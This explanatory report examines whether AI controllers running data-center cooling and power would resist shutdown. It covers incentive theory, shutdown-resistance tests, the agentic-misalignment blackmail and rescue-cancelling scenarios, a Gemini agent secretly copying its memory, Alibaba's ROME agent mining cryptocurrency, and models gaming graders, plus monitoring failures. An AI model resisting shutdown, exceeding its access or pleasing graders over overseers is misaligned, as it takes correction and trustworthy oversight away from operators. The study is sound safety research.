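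γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ ÷ (1 − γ) = 99

The expected loss from the shutdown is 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 points, so the controller gains from blocking it only if c is less than 9.9. If the controller counts only the next 12 steps, without discounting, the expected loss is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 points.

The result also depends on what kind of shutdown it is:

| Shutdown | Value of blocking, γ = 0.99 | Value of blocking, 12 steps |
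|---|---|---|
| One 0.1 chance, permanent | 9.9 | 1.2 |
| One 0.1 chance, with a restart three steps later | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A 0.1 chance at every step, which one block removes for good | 90.8 | 5.5 |

A controller has little reason to interfere with a brief restart, even if its horizon is long, but it has much more reason to interfere when permanent shutdown is a standing threat. Longer horizons strengthen this incentive. With γ at 0.9999, blocking a single permanent shutdown is worth about 1,000 points. If each step lasts five minutes, that γ gives the controller a horizon of roughly five weeks.

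A short horizon reduces the value of blocking shutdown but doesn't make it zero. If blocking takes one software command and carries no penalty, even the 12-step controller would gain from it.

### What counts after the controller stops

An energy controller's reward is usually the negative of the energy used. Suppose the plant uses 100 units per step and the program stops counting energy use when the controller shuts down. Over 12 steps, the controller scores −1,200 if it stays on and 0 if it shuts down immediately. The controller therefore gets a higher reward by shutting down, even though the plant keeps using energy under its fixed rules.

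Programmers could easily make this mistake, because reinforcement-learning software commonly assigns zero value to everything after an episode ends. Google's cooling system returns to the fixed rules after a constraint violation, so a controller trained with this error might learn to trigger that switch by letting the water get too warm.

The incentive changes if the controller's objective still counts energy used under the fixed rules. If the learned controller uses 90 units per step and the rules use 100, keeping control saves 10 units per step. A 0.1 chance of losing control for 12 steps then adds 12 units to expected energy use, so blocking the handover lowers the expected total if the blocking itself uses less than 12 units. When the fixed rules do better, as the PID controllers did at light load in the test by Lazic and colleagues, the controller gains by giving up control.

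LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives using as few resources as possible as an example of a goal that would limit an AI system's growth and power. An energy reward looks like such a goal, but under this second accounting it can still favor keeping control.

Counting the fallback's energy is better for most operators, since it matches the comparison they care about. But operators may want to shut the controller down for a reason the reward omits, such as a technician working on a pump. The controller would then have a small incentive to keep running when it should be off.

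### An energy optimizer and an uptime agent

BCOOLER looks only 15 minutes ahead, and none of its 12 commands changes the chance that someone will disconnect it. Even if its designers added a shutdown penalty to every candidate action's score, the penalty would be the same for all of them and wouldn't affect the choice.

By contrast, a long-horizon agent rewarded for uptime or completed jobs would have an incentive to keep the servers powered. Rewarding it for what happens under the fallback scheduler as well wouldn't remove that incentive, because servers without power complete no jobs, whoever schedules them. The agent could be indifferent to losing control of the scheduler and still gain by preventing people from opening the hall's breakers.

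The controller might not need to do anything unusual to avoid shutdown. Its normal work could include keeping the batteries full, postponing a breaker test and restarting interrupted jobs in another hall. The cost c would be close to zero, and engineers might find it hard to tell ordinary reliability work from shutdown resistance. This controller is hypothetical, but it would be natural for an operator to reward uptime and output.

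### How common such objectives are

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies how many possible objectives favor staying on. It uses Markov decision processes, which model an agent moving between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. To establish what "most" objectives favor, it considers every way of assigning a given set of rewards to the states.

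If an agent can settle permanently in any of three states, one of which is shutdown, and the states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign the rewards. An agent that maximizes its average reward over unlimited time would avoid shutdown in four of them, because shutdown gets the 3 in only two. With 1,000 such states and 1,000 different rewards, it would choose shutdown in one assignment out of 1,000. In Pac-Man, the player can reach thousands of lasting outcomes by staying alive but only one by dying immediately, so most reward functions favor staying alive.

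The shutdown result applies to agents that maximize long-run average reward. In a similar small example, Turner and colleagues point out that an agent that maximizes only its next reward has no overall tendency toward the side with more options, which supports giving controllers short horizons.

Two important limits are that designers don't assign rewards at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, and that trained systems rarely find the optimal policy. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also notes that Turner has since argued that reward is not what trained policies optimize.

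Krakovna and Kramár tried to extend the theory to goals that an agent learns in training. According to Thorstad, they treat every goal that fits the training data as equally likely, even if the goals differ greatly in new situations. Thorstad objects that real models generalize, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake.

The theorem is good evidence that a long-run objective chosen without considering shutdown could easily favor staying on, but it is weak evidence about any particular controller. For a cooling system with a known reward, an engineer can calculate whether staying on yields more reward than shutting down.

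### Giving credit for shutdown

If shutdown lowers an agent's score, designers could offset the loss. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines this idea in a model with a shutdown button. The agent acts, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again.

In an invented example, normal operation is worth 10 points and the chance of a press is 0.5. The agent can lower this to 0.2 by interfering, which costs it 1 point if nobody presses the button. If shutdown is worth 4 points, then

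- leaving the button alone gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7
- interfering gives 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8

so the agent interferes. If shutdown is worth 20 points, leaving the button alone gives 15. An equally costly action that raises the chance of a press to 0.8 gives 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 20 = 17.8, so the agent tries to get itself shut down. Soares and colleagues prove the general result that too little credit makes an agent pay to prevent shutdown and too much makes it pay to cause it. An agent without access to its own button might even do harm so that people would press it.

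*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that this danger is less serious than it seems and proposes giving AI systems the goal of being shut down. An agent that escaped human control would then switch itself off. The obvious drawback is that a cooling controller with this goal might hand over the plant as soon as it could.

A credit of 10 points would balance the scores in the example, but the right amount changes whenever the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues therefore considered utility indifference, in which a correction term keeps the expected score the same whether or not someone presses the button. The agent then won't give up any points to change the chance of a press. This method has two drawbacks.

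First, the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button, so it won't sacrifice anything to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent writing software for construction machinery that would make no effort to ensure the machines obey a shutdown command. Such an agent would give up a data center's management network for even a tiny energy saving. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes between an agent's decision to obey and whether the agent and any subagents actually shut down.

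The second problem is that the agent can gain by "managing the news". Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points if it waits. It could instead build a device that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, when the agent gets 10 points. The correction term gives it the same 10 points when the device presses the button, so building the device appears to guarantee 10 points. A scheduler with this flaw might arrange to be shut down whenever a training run went badly.

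Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements. They note that it is easy to make a simple agent shut down at the press of a button, but that this becomes difficult once an agent can consider disabling the button, manipulating people or building other agents that have no button.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved a more general result, which Thorstad sets out. An agent can press its shutdown button, leave it alone or try to prevent a press. Thornley assumes that:

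- its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available
- its preferences don't run in circles
- it prefers higher chances of better outcomes
- shifting probability between equally good outcomes makes no difference to it
- it plans by predicting its own later choices
- it cares about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself

If such an agent prefers what it expects from staying on to what it expects from shutdown, it will reliably keep the shutdown button from being pressed, and if it has the opposite preference, it will reliably cause the button to be pressed.

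One response is to train agents that have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Cullen, Thornley and colleagues did this in small grid worlds where agents collect coins. The agents learned to choose each length about equally often while collecting nearly as many coins as they could in the time. Thorstad illustrates a drawback with an example in which an agent can reach more coins by extending a two-step game to five steps. An agent trained this way extends the game only half the time, however many coins it gives up. An operator wouldn't want a cluster agent to skip maintenance half the time when that maintenance would keep it running longer.

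Thorstad also questions whether Thornley's theorem describes an agent that people have asked to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting but still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that would prefer to keep running may shut down when asked, because the request is evidence that people expect harm and because the agent may care about respecting it. This reply is reasonable for agents whose objectives include what people want, but it doesn't apply to an agent rewarded only for uptime. Thorstad is also mainly concerned with whether people could stop an agent from causing an existential catastrophe, not whether it would interfere with routine maintenance.

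### Learning as if interruptions won't recur

An agent can also learn to avoid shutdown through experience, without planning to. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot gets no reward for interrupted trips, going outside yields an average of 0.5, less than sorting indoors, so the robot learns to stay inside.

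Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behavior and not as part of its task. Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of each action by adding its reward to the estimated value of the next action:

- Q-learning uses the best next action, even if the agent doesn't take it.
- Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes.

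If the best next action is worth 10 but an operator forces one worth 2, Q-learning still updates its estimates using 10, while Sarsa uses 2 and gradually learns to avoid places where interruptions happen. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning eventually acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, and that Sarsa does too if its updates use an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. They prove a weaker version of this result for an idealized agent that can learn any computable, deterministic environment, and offer it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown.

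The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require a finite environment in which the agent can reach every state and keeps trying every action indefinitely. An operator can't let a controller do this in a data hall, because some actions would overheat it. Frequent interruptions could also prevent the necessary exploration, so in the proofs the agent can ignore some stop commands at first but must obey them more reliably over time. Ignoring stop commands might be acceptable in a simulator but not on a live plant.

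A scheduler that ignores future interruptions might also start a long job just before planned maintenance. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem, since the agent should prepare for them without resisting. They say it is unclear whether their approach extends to methods that search directly for a good policy.

### Making the agent unsure of its objective

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that has a positive reason to allow shutdown. The agent tries to maximize what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

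Suppose an agent wants to raise a cluster's coolant temperature. It believes there is a 0.7 chance that the change is worth 10 points to the operators and a 0.3 chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point, and switching off is worth 0. If the operators know which case is true and stop only the harmful change, waiting for their decision has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. The agent does best by not disabling its off switch, because the operators' decision gives it information it lacks.

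The advantage of waiting shrinks as operators make more mistakes. Waiting would still be better than acting if they chose wrongly 46% of the time or less, but at 50% it would be worth only 0.5 points. An agent that was certain the change was worth 10 points would gain nothing from their judgment. If they made mistakes one time in ten, waiting would be worth 9 points and bypassing them 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

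Later work complicates the result. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are not fully rational, uncertainty is necessary for the agent to leave its off switch enabled. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), giving either side more information can make the agent defer more or less. So better monitoring of a plant would not necessarily make such an agent more willing to defer to its operators.

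Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that an agent more uncertain than the evidence justifies produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions available. Waiting for a person to respond also takes time, which a controller like Phaidra's doesn't have. The researchers' model covers a single decision in which the person's response is the agent's only source of information. If the agent had other sources, it might disable the off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

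Soares and colleagues object that if programmers make a mistake in how the agent learns what people want, the agent may become confident in the wrong answer and resist correction. For example, an agent that learned what operators want only from uptime figures could become very sure that they never want to turn anything off.

### Incentives hidden in retraining

Giving a controller a short horizon, which looks like the simplest remedy, makes it worse at decisions with delayed effects, such as when to switch off a chiller. The horizon also may not stay short once engineers use controllers' results to retrain or select them.

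Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied algorithms that change the data they later receive. They call this auto-induced distributional shift. It can be desirable, as when a collision warning system prevents collisions and so records fewer of them. But a system that recommends news could improve its predictions by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

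An incentive can exist without affecting a learner. For example, a learner that counts only its immediate reward shouldn't give up reward now to get easier data later. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past choices. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward now and raises it in the next round, so an agent that counts only its immediate reward should never learn to cooperate.

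Q-learning sometimes learned to cooperate anyway. Failures also appeared when the team added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still counted only its immediate reward, but selection compared results over a longer period and favored learners that had given up immediate reward for more reward later.

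BCOOLER influences its own future data because it retrains every day on the results of its commands. This alone doesn't give it a long-term goal. But an operator might run several versions of a job scheduler for a month each and keep the one that completed the most work. This selection would favor behavior that kept a version running all month, even if every version planned only an hour ahead and had no model of its own shutdown. Some of that behavior would be good, such as avoiding crashes. Some could be harmful, such as running jobs in a way that made operators reluctant to interrupt them.

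Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves learners between copies of an environment so that none benefits later from its own earlier actions. It worked in their simple tests but not in a simulation of news recommendation. It would be hard to use in cooling plants, which are rarely identical and take time to settle after each handover. An easier precaution would be to keep time in control from affecting the comparison, for example by scoring each version per hour of operation. But this would still reward a version for giving up control whenever conditions were difficult.

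### Keeping the shutdown equipment out of reach

The remaining remedy is to deny the controller access to shutdown equipment without changing its objective, which also prevents accidental interference. This is easy for a cooling controller, because engineers can review every command it can issue and remove any that affect a shutdown path.

The drawback is that people have to look after that equipment themselves. An agent without access to the management network can't repair it overnight, and a scheduler that can't move breaker tests will sometimes lose work when they run. The controller may also save less energy, since it can't switch off devices that sit idle until an emergency.

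The method is less dependable for an agent that can run code or send messages, because no one can list everything such an agent might do. It might affect a shutdown indirectly, by persuading an operator to delay it or by moving jobs to another site. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a more capable version might find a way that its creators missed. That is a good reason to also fix the objective of an agent that runs a data center, but it doesn't justify giving the agent access to the breakers before researchers know how to do so.

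## What tests and incidents show about AI models and their own shutdown

The theoretical arguments concern idealized agents with known objectives. Nobody can read a language model's objectives from its code, so researchers ask models to stop and record what they do, including any shutdown resistance, which is behavior that prevents or delays a system's own shutdown. These results don't apply to today's cooling controllers, which have no representation of their own shutdown.

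### Asking an agent to stop working

The newest results come from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), which inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of AI agents doing software work and tested how each of seven models responded. The six requests ranged from a plain "Stop now, please" to a notice that a production system was down and needed the agent's resources. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator. The study used 50 tasks from each of three collections and inserted each request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests.

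On average, models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of tests on each of the three, while Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, failed in 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.

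The team also ran a smaller test without the signature check, with 300 responses per model on each benchmark. In a third test, they hid false shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read during their tasks. There, stopping was the mistake. These are the Terminal-Bench results:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a false request |
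|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When stop requests were unsigned, Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones and almost all the false ones. Gemini obeyed most requests of both kinds. An agent that helps run a cluster reads logs and job names that customers can write, so ignoring a genuine request or obeying a false one could do harm. Signing stop commands should help prevent both mistakes.

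On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the signature check had confirmed the shutdown request. Models often gave unfinished work as the reason. Kimi, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". Some failures were milder than the word "failure" suggests. In 18.5% of those on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" response.

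The tests measure only whether a model obeys a shutdown request it has received. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The tests also blocked every command the models proposed, so they don't show whether a model that kept working could have prevented a real shutdown.

Models may behave differently if they recognize a test. The team asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 or higher. The SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The SWE-chat rates are therefore probably the better guide to ordinary software work.

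### Palisade's math problems

The best-known experiment on shutdown resistance is by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. They first reported results in 2025 and later expanded the study to 13 models. According to Thorstad, each model solved a series of math problems, running a command to get each one. Partway through, it received a warning that running the command again would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

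OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs when it would have kept them from finishing the task and nobody had told them to allow it. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the message said that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

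An operator would probably put such a rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally outrank a user's message. But *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that most models became more likely to resist shutdown when Schlatter and colleagues moved the rule there. Operators therefore can't assume that an instruction works better in a more authoritative position, and have to test its exact wording and placement.

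### Ambiguous instructions or self-preservation?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation than a survival drive. The models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and didn't know which came first. DeepMind's researchers rebuilt the experiment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions:

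- With no advance warning about shutdown, it complied 7% of the time.
- When the first message said that a shutdown might come and that it must comply, it did so 84% of the time.
- When the message also said that shutdown took priority, and explained how to comply, it did so every time.
- It still complied every time when the message added that a newer model would replace it and that its machine would be wiped.

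The 7% figure makes the original behavior look worse than it was. DeepMind counted anything except immediately running the next command as non-compliance, including submitting answers early or saving results, while Palisade counted only successful resistance.

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each. In another test, the shutdown request came only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied in every run.

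Palisade had meanwhile tested its own clearer instructions and found that some resistance remained. DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its version of the experiment and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's. However, the two groups agree that unfinished work contributes to the behavior. *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, Palisade's published paper by Schlatter and colleagues, also attributes the resistance to it.

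Palisade Research later repeated the experiment in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, using a robot dog that patrolled a room under a language model's control. The model could see through the dog's camera, and the room contained a large red button labeled "DOG SHUTDOWN". After seeing a person press it, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Telling it to allow shutdown reduced the behavior but didn't eliminate it in simulation.

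Ten trials are too few to tell whether the physical rate really differs from the simulated one. The more useful lesson is that the button worked through software the model could change. A button that cut the battery's circuit directly would have stopped the dog whatever the model did.

In DeepMind's runs, a few sentences of clearer instructions changed Gemini's behavior so much that its resistance to shutdown in this experiment is poor evidence of a strong survival drive. DeepMind accepts that the results don't rule out a mild one. Gemini's reasoning also often mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle, which makes its motives harder to judge.

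The runs don't show which clarification mattered most, because the successful message both set the priority and told the model to keep running the command. It included the second instruction because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept shutdown. Thorstad says that telling models the reason for the shutdown also eliminated resistance. But the runs that gave replacement as the reason kept the other clarifications, so they can't show that the reason had any effect of its own.

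Perfect compliance in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an operator who sent 1,000 stop requests a day would see about three fail. DeepMind doesn't claim that its instructions would work in other settings.

One reader of DeepMind's post objected that "ambiguity" misses the point, because the models worked out that shutdown would prevent them from reaching their goal. The reader argued that this is the reasoning theorists worry about, and that clear instructions merely outweighed it. One of the researchers replied that a model can reason this way about a task it has just received without having a general tendency to preserve itself, and that the experiment provides evidence only of reasoning about the task.

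The distinction matters less to a data center operator than to theorists, because an agent that ignores a stop request in order to finish a job is still running. DeepMind's test with the shutdown at the end of the task also has no equivalent for an agent that keeps a cluster available, since that job never ends and every shutdown interrupts it.

### The person in the server room

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent pursues its own aims against the wishes of the people it works for. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email learned that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the supervisor in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79% (Fortune, 2025).

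In another scenario, according to the research institute LawAI, the model monitored a company's emergency alerts and could cancel any that didn't seem to need a response. The executive responsible for shutting the model down was trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen and lethal heat. An automatic call for help had to pass through the model, and most of the models tested canceled it.

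Fortune called this setup "deliberately extreme", and the software developer Simon Willison called it "particularly contrived". The researchers gave the model a motive to let a person die and the power to block the rescue. The result shows that many models of that generation would take a lethal action in a simulation when the setup made it useful to them. It does not show how often an AI system would endanger someone in a real data center, because no sensible operator would give a system both that motive and that power.

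The scenario also contains an engineering mistake that real sites could make in a milder form. An operator tired of false alarms might well ask a language model to filter them. The rules for separating control from protection would instead require life-safety alarms to go straight to responders. The model could add information to an alarm but not cancel it.

The researchers acknowledge that this kind of evidence is limited, as Thorstad notes. Their follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), explains why its rates should be treated with caution. The team deliberately searched for failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they hadn't found the setup that would make that model fail. Most of the rates come from 20 runs per model.

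### Newer models

Anthropic says it has made substantial progress on the original blackmail test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the Claude 4 models' failures mainly to gaps in their safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations without tools. When the models acted as agents in a dramatic situation, they seem to have fallen back on patterns from the text they were first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

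Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three scenarios. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. Examples in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well with far less data, although they were very different from the test scenarios.

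A low blackmail rate in testing can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. In separate work that Lynch and colleagues cite, researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing a test, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Some of its good behavior therefore seems to have depended on treating the situation as a test.

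In a newer case, Lynch and colleagues told a simulated Gemini agent to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began to wind down its work, the agent copied its memory files to a public site. When told to remove the copy, it removed the visible request for others to preserve the files but secretly made another copy. This is a single example from a search for failures, so it doesn't show how often such behavior occurs. But a test that recorded only whether the agent eventually stopped would have missed the copies.

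### The Alibaba mining incident

Researchers designed these tests to provoke the behavior, but an incident at Alibaba arose during ordinary training. *Let It Flow* (2025), the company's paper on an agent model called ROME, reports that a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attack. But the alerts recurred across several training runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

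The logs showed that the agent had diverted some of its GPUs to mining cryptocurrency and, in another case, opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer. Neither action was requested in its tasks or needed to complete them.

This is a first-hand account, and matching the firewall's records with the agent's own logs makes an outside attacker a less likely explanation. But the team doesn't say how many episodes were involved or how much computing power the mining used. They call the behavior a side effect of reinforcement learning but don't show what in the training encouraged it. They also don't connect it with shutdown, and mining alone doesn't show that the agent was seeking resources for a later purpose.

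Of all these cases, the incident is closest to a data center's real operations, because an agent redirected computing hardware that its operators had assigned to training it, without needing access to cooling or power equipment. The agent also evaded the limits of its intended sandbox, so operators shouldn't rely on a sandbox alone to keep an agent from a shutdown path.

### Learning to please the grader

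Reinforcement learning rewards a language model when a grader, usually automated, approves of its output. The model could learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards, and the two look identical as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell which of the two a model has learned.

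Researchers took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version, one on each of two sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

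The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Each percentage comes from about 300 runs. Sensitivity to the grader also tended to grow during training across 14 other coding tests, which used harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks. Sensitivity to differences between the other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little.

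The method has some support because it identified the correct party when the team tested it on models they had trained to please a known party. But the o3 versions lacked the safety training that a released model gets, and the results cover only coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues cite weaker signs in newer models. In Claude Opus 4.8, for example, an internal monitor found that the model was aware of a grader without saying so in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

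Results from Højmark and colleagues suggest a risk for anyone who trains an agent to run a cluster, although the researchers didn't test shutdown or uptime. Suppose the developers instruct the agent to obey stop commands, but the grader scores simulated incidents by the percentage of time the servers stay up and counts a deliberate shutdown as downtime. An agent that had learned to follow the grader would tend to put uptime ahead of a stop command. If the grader relied on the agent's reports, the agent might also report that a rack was up when it was down.

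The 9% figure suggests a partial remedy, since the same late version mostly kept its promise when it had learned that the grader valued honesty. Developers could score an agent as successful if it shuts down promptly and completely, and as failing if it delays. The agent would still be following the grader, however, and Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may behave unpredictably when nobody is grading it, as in normal operation.

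### From these tests to a real plant

The tasks in these studies were coding, math, office email and a patrol by a robot dog. No model ran a real cooling or power plant, or controlled simulated facility equipment that it depended on. Applying the results to an AI that controls the facility it runs in therefore takes judgment, and there are reasons to expect both lower and higher rates of shutdown resistance.

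Planned shutdowns are routine in a data center, and operators can sign their requests, state the requests' priority clearly and test the exact wording in advance. The newest leading models did well under roughly those conditions. Shutdown resistance may also be less common than other failures in ordinary settings. *The Law of Stop* cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which resistance was among the least frequent kinds of misbehavior, at about 16%. That is still much higher than most of the rates in Biyani and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the setup.

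An operations agent may run for months, and its ordinary reliability work could delay a shutdown without looking wrong. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the Claude 4 failures to safety training that covered conversations but didn't carry over reliably to agents with tools. Similarly, training that covers office and coding agents may not carry over to agents in control rooms.

The equipment an agent can reach probably matters more than how often it resists shutdown in tests. *The Law of Stop* points out that a model's output can't prevent a shutdown unless a program acts on it. A model that refuses every shutdown request will still stop when someone opens the right breakers, as long as it can't influence them and has no copy elsewhere. A model that resists only once in 1,000 requests could be more dangerous if it can also postpone breaker tests.

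Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent control of a simulated cluster and cooling plant, such as the digital twin of Frontier, and telling it which rack its own model runs on. They would then schedule maintenance on that rack and record whether the agent delays the work, moves itself or changes the power settings. Repeating the runs with the agent's model on a different rack would show how much of the behavior comes from its dependence on the equipment rather than from an ordinary effort to keep servers running.

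## Monitoring a controller that shares equipment with its monitors

A breaker stops an AI system only if someone decides to open it, and that decision depends on what people can see. Operators mostly see a plant through sensors, logs, alarms and dashboards, which often run on the same power, cooling and networks as everything else on site. If an AI system manages that infrastructure, oversight can fail in three ways. The monitor can stop working along with the controller. The controller's actions can change what the monitor shows. People can also have accurate readings but be unable to judge whether the controller is acting sensibly.

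These problems can arise even if an AI system hides nothing. Today's narrow controllers have no model of their monitors or of their own shutdown. The best evidence for these problems comes from ordinary outages with no reported link to learned controllers.

### Losing the alarms and the plant together

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio across the northeastern United States and into Canada. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had lost their alarms beforehand without knowing it. The alarm software stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m. while processing a single event, and the system had no alarm to warn operators of this failure. At 2:41 the server running the software failed, and its work moved to a backup. The alarm program was still stalled after the transfer, and the backup failed 13 minutes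 later.

Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds then took up to 59 seconds to refresh. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading, and there is no sign that any operator noticed. The servers had automatically paged the IT staff, who restarted one of them and saw that all its processes were running. They didn't ask the control room whether the alarms worked, and the alarms were still frozen.

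FirstEnergy's sensors worked throughout, and neighboring grid organizations received accurate data from them. When the neighbors phoned to report trouble, FirstEnergy's operators discounted the warnings because their own outdated information showed nothing wrong. The IT staff heard about the alarm problem at 3:42 p.m., about 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. Only a full restart would have fixed it, but the operators decided against one because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have left them with even less information.

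A data center whose dashboard runs as a job on the cluster could fail in a similar way. A cooling fault that slowed the cluster would also slow the dashboard, and until an alarm appeared, the screen would look the same as it does when the plant is healthy.

Automation can also cause a fault that disrupts its own monitoring. In December 2021, according to AWS (2021), an automated action to scale up one service set off a surge of connections that overwhelmed the devices linking Amazon's main network to an internal network that hosted its monitoring. Engineers had to work from logs, and their tools for deploying fixes ran on the same internal network. The devices took almost seven hours to recover fully.

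Monitoring bought from another company may still depend on the same infrastructure as the system it monitors. During a Google Cloud outage in June 2025, Google posted its first notice about an hour late because its status page was down too, according to a copy of its report published by Ventrata, a customer. CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage* adds that customers' monitoring failed, leaving them without incident signals. Grafana (2025), which sells dashboards and alerts, warned that the outage might affect all its cloud products, even for customers hosted on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud.

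### Readings that the controller shapes

Suppose a heat exchanger is slowly clogging. The controller opens a valve a little further each week, so the coolant stays at 40°C and the temperature alarm never sounds. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature starts to climb and the plant has no reserve cooling left. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on people who supervise automatic plants, points out that good control hides a developing fault until it is too large to control. A simple PID loop can do this, but a learned controller can also spread the correction over a dozen settings, so the trend may not stand out in any one of them. Alarms on valve positions and pump speeds, as well as on temperatures, would give earlier warning.

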